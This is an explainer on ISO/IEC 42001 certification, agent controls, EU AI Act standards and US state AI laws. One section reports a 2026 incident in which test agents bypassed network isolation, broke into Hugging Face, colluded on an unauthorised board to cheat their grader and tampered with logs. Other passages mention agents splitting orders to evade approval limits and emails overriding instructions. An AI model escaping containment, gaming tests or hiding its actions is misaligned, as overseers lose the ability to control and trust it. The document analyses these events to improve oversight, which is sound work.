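Even agents that know each other's identity can misunderstand each other. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) point out that most current agents communicate in ordinary language, without a fixed meaning for each type of message. If the purchasing agent asks, "Could you deliver 500 boxes by Friday?", the supplier's agent might treat this as a question or as an order. Older languages for software agents avoided this by using different message types for requests and commitments. If the company anticipates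 such a mistake, A.10.2 gives it a reason to settle in advance who pays for it.

A.8.3 offers some help to people outside the company by requiring the company to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. A supplier that receives 840 orders overnight, for example, could report them the next morning.

### The case for a technology-neutral standard

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that a standard for all AI systems shouldn't need a separate control for each new type. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes are proposed or occur. Replacing a chatbot with an agent that can spend money is surely a significant change, so a company that relied on its old assessment would have a nonconformity. Clause 6.1.3 then requires the company to identify any controls it needs beyond those in Annex A. If the assessment shows that the agent could overspend, the company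 must treat that risk or have designated managers accept it.

This is a good answer to the claim that the standard ignores agents, and it would also help many companies. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Others may never have listed what their agents can access, and a proper risk assessment would make them do so.

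ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how strong a control has to be. One company might cap its purchasing agent's account at £500 a day, so that the ordering software rejects anything more. Another might write "never spend more than £500 a day" in the agent's instructions and list that as its control. The second control fails if the model misreads the instruction or a fraudulent email overrides it. Clause 8.1 requires both companies to monitor whether their controls are effective, so an auditor could ask the second one to show that its instruction works. But the standard doesn't require that company to use a cap instead, and an auditor with little experience of agents may not realise that the instruction is a weaker control.

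### Where to block an action

Koch and Wellbrock reviewed 24 sources on agents, including ISO standards, and found that general standards set out what an organisation should govern, but not when software should block an action or ask for approval. They worked from ISO's public summaries instead of the full standards, but the controls in Annex A support this finding.

They propose a test for deciding which rules software should enforce while the agent is running. A rule qualifies if it meets three conditions:

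block or approve at the time = observable and decidable and timely

Software can enforce a rule on an AI agent only if it can detect the action before it happens, the rule is clear enough to apply automatically, and there is time to intervene. "Order only from approved suppliers" meets all three conditions. "Treat suppliers fairly" is too vague for software to apply, so people have to review the agent's choices afterwards, using its records.

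A clear rule can still fail if the company doesn't apply it at the moment the agent acts. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, a company has the right rule, but its agent uses an outdated supplier record and sends an order to a firm that is no longer approved. Stricter rules aren't always better, either. In another example, a rule against unlisted suppliers blocks a legitimate emergency purchase.

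Some rules also have to depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose every order over £500 needs approval, and the agent splits a £1,800 purchase into four orders of £450, each within the limit. A rule that adds up related orders would catch the second one, which brings the total to £900. Koch and Wellbrock cite research that treats such rules as functions of the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step and the state of the organisation.

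Their framework is a proposal, and no experiment shows that it prevents mistakes. They cite research which found that a model's refusal to do something harmful in text doesn't reliably carry over to its use of tools. A company that tests only what its agent writes may therefore miss what the agent would do with a working account. Control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, lets the company decide whether to test tool use as well.

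### STAR for AI and AIUC-1

Two newer schemes are more specific than ISO/IEC 42001: STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, and AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Trout and colleagues compare them with the standard, using hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as an example. The purchasing agent might invent a discount and order extra stock to take advantage of it.

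| | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Focus | Managing any machine-learning system | Cybersecurity of systems built on language models | Security, safety and reliability of such systems, especially agents |
| Hallucinations | Not named | A general control on checking outputs | Dedicated controls with specific safeguards |
| Performance benchmarks | None | None | Required, in quarterly tests |

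Trout and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a foundation that the two newer schemes put into operation. Both schemes map their controls to it, so a company could use the ISO standard to manage its AI work and ask the vendor of its purchasing agent for an AIUC-1 certificate. That certificate wouldn't cover the cloud and model providers that the vendor relies on, because AIUC-1 has no controls for them.

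Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC-1's owner, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. In their disclosure, they say they applied the same criteria to every standard and used only the published texts. They add that the other co-authors reviewed the section but take no position on AIUC-1's merits. The Cloud Security Alliance also has an interest in its own scheme's success, although it didn't write the comparison.

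The comparison is slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 42001. It describes the control on verification and validation as having no further guidance, but Annex B gives some. The main contrast still holds because that guidance contains no benchmark. The hallucination example doesn't show how either newer scheme would limit an agent's spending, so a buyer should check that separately.

### The draft European standards

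European standards bodies are drafting a set of standards to support the EU's AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines how far these standards deal with agents, using working documents from January 2026. Most of the drafts were still confidential, so the paper describes their scope and infers from the Act what they would have to contain. The final texts could differ.

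Neither the Act nor the drafts treat agents as a separate category. But Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, to cover permissions, and they argue that a company must enforce limits outside the model. They say an instruction not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. An agent that only summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but can't send or delete them. The purchasing agent would need an account that the ordering system itself restricts.

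Nannini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prEN 18229-1, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. A model may have learned in training to get round human checks, so oversight also has to work from outside the model. Reviewing actions afterwards may not be enough if they are irreversible and the remaining risk is too high. Those actions would then need approval beforehand, and Nannini and colleagues suggest holding back only the tasks that depend on that approval. For example, the purchasing agent could wait for approval to order gloves while it carries on ordering soap.

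An agent's behaviour can also drift as it builds up memory or finds new ways to combine its tools. To detect this, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with what the company originally assessed. ISO/IEC 42001 requires monitoring, but none of its controls calls for such snapshots.

The drafts may therefore come closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to requiring hard limits, but they might still fall short. Nannini and colleagues cite The Future Society's prediction, in a report, that the drafts "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The drafts also support requirements for high-risk AI systems, and an agent that buys gloves probably isn't one.

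### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. They worked together for days to trick the software that scored their tests, and tried to tamper with logs. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour.

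The incident helps show what any management system could do about agents, whether or not the company has a certificate. Good procedures can catch some of the kinds of failure involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. This timeline comes from OpenAI, since the outside investigation concentrated on 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had set as its scope.

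Some requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 could help here. Clause 9.1 requires a company to decide when to analyse its monitoring results, and control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns, which the guidance suggests should reach management promptly. If the first escape breaks one of the company's own rules, clause 10.2 also requires the company to find out whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. These requirements help only if somebody recognises the warning, but two months is long enough for a reporting process to make a difference.

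Another management question is why the tests ran without the guardrails that OpenAI had on its products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that those guardrails would have detected the agents' actions as unsafe. If the company is right, a risk assessment comparing the research and product environments might have shown that the guardrails were missing from the tests.

Once the tests were under way, procedures such as weekly meetings and yearly audits were too slow to stop the agents from cheating. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the test. The environments needed technical barriers that kept the agents apart and off the internet, and logs that the agents couldn't change. Network isolation also failed in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed the same month.

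OpenAI's planned remedies include stronger network and access protections, confined environments and automated security tests, along with better monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for correcting failures, but a company could conform without these technical barriers unless its own risk assessment or rules required them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the security firm's advisers still see open questions about which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

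### Standards under development

ISO and IEC are working on several documents that could help. SC 42, the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, is responsible for the first two below, and SC 27, the information security committee, for the third. Nannini and colleagues give the status of all three as of April 2026:

- An amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terminology, should address definitions of AI agents.
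- ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, went to a draft ballot in November 2025. It assumes that a single system presents its results to a human reviewer, which doesn't fit agents that pass work to one another.
- ISO/IEC 27090, on cybersecurity, reached its final draft in March 2026. It covers prompt injection and the misuse of permissions through chains of tools.

The documents on oversight and cybersecurity are guidance, so an auditor couldn't record a nonconformity just because a company ignored them. The new definitions may not automatically apply to ISO/IEC 42001 either, because it cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 and, under its rule for dated references, only the cited edition applies.

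ISO/IEC 42005, which covers impact assessment, works reasonably well for a single agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, it has no method for tracing who is affected when one agent delegates to others. A company could assess how its purchasing agent affects suppliers and still overlook the drivers whose shifts a supplier's agent rearranges.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its request for information, with comments due by 9 March, covered topics including prompt injection, governance controls and agent identity. ISO/IEC 42001 helps the purchasing company least with agent identity. For now, the company can set its own rules in the supply contract. It could specify, for example, that its agent will accept messages only from an account the supplier has registered, and that no order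 counts until both companies' ordering systems have confirmed it.

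## How laws treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has only the legal weight that a particular law gives it. The EU's AI Act gives it no automatic credit. A few American states have passed laws that reward a company for following the standard or a similar one, but usually only if the company also found its own violation.

### What Article 17 requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market under their own name. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and Nannini and colleagues classify software that screens and ranks CVs as high-risk. The company with the applicant-screening tool is therefore one of these providers if it sells the tool in the EU.

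Article 17 requires each provider to have a documented quality management system. The system must cover thirteen things, including testing, data management, reports of serious incidents and a strategy for complying with the Act. The article doesn't explain in detail how to build such a system. A new European standard is meant to do that, according to *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026).

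For recruitment tools, the EU AI Act lets the provider check its own quality management system and declare that the product complies. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can therefore add an outside check that the law doesn't require. But a certificate doesn't protect a provider that breaches Article 17 from a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### The new dates

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for recruitment tools, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The EU delayed the duties partly because the supporting standards were late. The new dates are fixed, so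 further delays to standards won't automatically move them.

A system put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. If the screening company launches its tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, private employers could use it for years without Article 17 applying to it. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might then be the only outside check on how the company manages the tool, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

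### A European standard is not a harmonised one

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Its members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, had to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards by September, according to the foreword that iTeh reproduces. This doesn't require any company to use the standard, and it doesn't change what the AI Act accepts as evidence.

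A harmonised standard goes through a different process, which the European Commission described to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks a European standards body to write the standard, then reviews the result. If satisfied, it adopts a decision to publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a standard cited in the Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

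EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 began as an international text that the European Commission had not requested for the EU AI Act. None of the four annexes listed in its table of contents links the standard's clauses to the Act's articles. CEN's *prEN 18286*, the draft standard for Article 17, did have such an annex, called Annex ZA.

The Official Journal doesn't appear to have cited EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 for the AI Act. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a 2 December update from the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a different standard, EN 18286, as the first to be cited. A company that advertises its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as "conformity with the European standard on AI" would be describing the text's status accurately, but a customer could easily mistake this for a claim about the law.

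The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that a product does not comply. Suppose an authority questions the screening company's quality management system in 2028. If the company follows a harmonised standard for Article 17, the authority must show that the system falls short. If the company has only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, that certificate is not enough to prove compliance, and the company must show how its procedures meet each of the thirteen items. It may well succeed, since harmonised standards are voluntary and a provider can prove compliance in another way.

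### Two ideas of risk

The substantive objection to using ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act is that the two texts protect different things. The standard defines risk as any "effect of uncertainty" and lets the organisation set the objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

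The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 also differ in what they examine. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes the presumption of conformity as granted to AI systems. According to AIQI, the Act focuses on individual systems and product safety, while the standard focuses on organisational practices. A note to clause 6.1.1 of the standard lets an organisation determine its risks for "groupings" of AI systems, whereas Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system for each high-risk one.

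Suppose the screening tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, and the company's own limit is 5%. The company can accept that risk under ISO/IEC 42001, but Article 9 requires it to eliminate or reduce the risk through the tool's design as far as technically feasible. If retraining the model on better data would cut the rate to 1%, the company would have trouble defending 3%, whatever limit it had chosen.

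Like ISO/IEC 42001, the Act doesn't set a maximum error rate. Providers define their own test thresholds, which have to suit the system's purpose, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that takes the standard's impact assessment seriously may also identify much the same harms as it would under Article 9. But under the standard, a company's commercial objectives can influence which of those harms it treats, whereas under the Act an authority can reject its judgement and order the product off the market.

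### The standard written for Article 17

EN 18286:2026, the standard meant for Article 17, was called prEN 18286 as a draft. According to Longterm Wiki, it reached public enquiry on 30 October 2025, before any other AI Act standard, and completed that stage in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that it was adopted on 12 July and became a harmonised standard on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

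EN 18286 applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard will give companies a clearer way to show that they conform with the Act, "especially Article 17". An employer that only buys the screening tool can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but normally has no Article 17 duty.

There is some doubt about how the presumption works for Article 17. The European Commission's standardisation request, which predates the Omnibus, describes Article 40 as giving a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. But Arthur Cox says that providers using EN 18286 will benefit from a presumption for Article 17. A company in a dispute would need to check the amended Act and the Commission's decision.

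Another objection is that EN 18286 mixes product requirements with management-system requirements. The consumer organisation ANEC, in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), says the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. These concern the product as much as the organisation. This makes an audit harder to define, because certification bodies follow one set of rules for management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1) and another for products (ISO/IEC 17065). An auditor who finds a good procedure for testing bias but a biased tool has to know whether the audit covers the procedure or the tool.

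The mixture comes largely from the Act, however. Article 17 requires a management system to ensure that products comply with the law, so a standard that didn't cover the products would leave much of that purpose unmet. The Act sets the product requirements in separate articles, and a presumption of conformity with Article 17 wouldn't establish that the screening tool is accurate or properly supervised. The standards for those requirements were still working drafts early in 2026. CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, were aiming to finish them by the end of the year.

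In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the development of harmonised standards more transparent. Companies will rely on these standards to show that they obey the law, so it matters who wrote them and whose objections the drafters rejected.

### Credit under American state laws

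Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, is the best-known American law to name ISO/IEC 42001. It was written to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. As passed, it used the standard in two ways:

- An organisation using high-risk AI had to have a reasonable risk management programme. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework were among the benchmarks for judging what was reasonable.
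- A company facing action by the state's attorney general had a defence if it had found and cured its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The law named the same two documents here.

If the screening tool marked down older applicants, a certified company that learned of this from the attorney general would not have met the first half of the defence, because it didn't find the problem itself. A company with no certificate could have met both halves if it followed a recognised framework, found the bias in its own tests and fixed it. The defence required compliance with the framework, so a certificate would have been evidence of compliance but not a requirement.

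The company also had to prove its defence. A certificate would help if its scope included the screening tool and the company hadn't replaced the model since the last audit.

Colorado postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 while lawmakers argued over whether to replace it. A company needs to check which version now applies before relying on the defence in the 2024 version.

Texas took a similar approach in House Bill 149, which took effect in January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard likely counts as such a framework. A company can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through user feedback or adversarial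 testing, and it then doesn't need to show that it follows a framework.

Another reason the credit matters less in Texas is that the law's ban on discrimination covers only developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory outcome alone is not enough to prove intent. A careless company might therefore win without following any framework, and a company that set out to discriminate would gain little from showing that its documents were in order.

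Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy, instead of offering them a defence. The policy must consider recognised frameworks, including ISO's AI standard. Considering a standard is much less demanding than conforming to it, and the Act doesn't require a certificate.

None of these laws gives a company general immunity from lawsuits. The Colorado and Texas laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general, so their defences don't apply to a claim that a rejected job applicant brings under federal discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed an age discrimination case over applicant-screening software to proceed as a collective action in 2025. A defendant in such a case could offer its certificate as evidence of care, but the applicants' lawyers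 could ask for the risk assessments behind it. If those records show that the company knew about the bias and accepted it, they would help the applicants' case.

### Could a certificate satisfy an audit law?

An audit law may specify what the auditor has to examine, what counts as passing and who may do the work. A certificate can satisfy the law only if the ISO/IEC 42001 audit matches on every point that the law specifies. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, shows how far apart the two can be. It prohibits employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

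impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If the screening tool advances 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace the audit required by Local Law 144, because certification auditors don't normally calculate the impact ratio and the certificate doesn't include it. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require a comparison of applicants with and without career gaps, which a good impact assessment might include.

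The measures aimed at frontier developers ask for different things:

| Measure | Main demands | Could a certificate satisfy an audit duty? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | There is no compulsory outside audit to satisfy |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers publish their safety approach and report incidents within 72 hours | It relies on disclosure and state oversight instead of an outside audit |
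| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private bodies approved by the state certify developers that volunteer | No, unless the state approved the certification body and its plan for this purpose |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | AI auditors enrol on a state register and follow rules on independence and reporting | It regulates auditors and doesn't itself order an audit |

SB 53 comes closest to giving ISO/IEC 42001 a role. A large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and the developer could mention its certificate there. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. A developer that cited its certificate for this second requirement would be exaggerating, unless the auditors had examined those risks. An early version of SB 53 would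 have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

The original version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have protected them much more than the credit in Colorado or Texas, because it would have applied to claims by the people harmed. The state-approved bodies would have had to explain how they would assess and monitor AI risks, so a developer couldn't have obtained the defence through an ordinary certification body. Any audit duty on frontier developers in Illinois under SB 315 would also have to be compared with what ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine.

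### How much preparatory work certification does

Supporters of certification can reply that sensible companies treat the certificate as a head start on legal compliance, not as proof of it. A company with a working AI management system already has a list of its AI systems, people responsible for them and a habit of keeping records. The thirteen items in Article 17 of the AI Act, grouped below, show roughly how far this helps a provider comply.

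| Article 17 item | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the provider may still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy (a) | 5.2, 6.3 | The Act's conformity assessment and its rules for modified systems |
| Design, development and testing (b–d) | A.6 | Little, if it adopted these controls and applied them to the product |
| Technical specifications (e) | A.6.2.2 | How it will meet legal requirements that its chosen standards don't cover |
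| Data management (f) | A.7 | The Act's own criteria for training and test data |
| Risk management (g) | 6.1, 8.2, 8.3 | A process for each system, aimed at health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (h, i) | 9.1, A.6.2.6, A.8.4 | A monitoring plan under the Act and reports to authorities by its deadlines |
| Dealing with authorities and others (j) | 7.4, A.8.5 | Procedures for the specific bodies the Act names |
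| Records, resources and accountability (k–m) | 5.3, 7.1, 7.5, A.4 | Little, apart from the Act's rules on how long to keep documents |

ISO/IEC 42001 addresses each of the thirteen items in Article 17 to some degree, but counting all thirteen as met would be misleading. Its general requirements, such as keeping records and assigning responsibility, carry over most easily. A certified company must add the most on risk, incidents and dealings with the authorities, which are the parts of Article 17 that do most to protect people outside the company. A company that excluded the standard's controls on data or testing also has more left to do than one might assume from its certificate.

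The head start probably helps most when a small company has no quality system, because it would have to learn document control and internal auditing for either standard. A medical device manufacturer already has a quality system that its regulators inspect, and may find it quicker to add the Act's requirements to that system.

The screening company has until December 2027 to comply. If it wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customers, it can make its records more useful to a regulator by writing its risk criteria around harm to applicants from the start, including the tool in the scope, and keeping the controls on data, testing and logs. If it sells only in the EU and its customers haven't asked for the certificate, it would do better to start with EN 18286.
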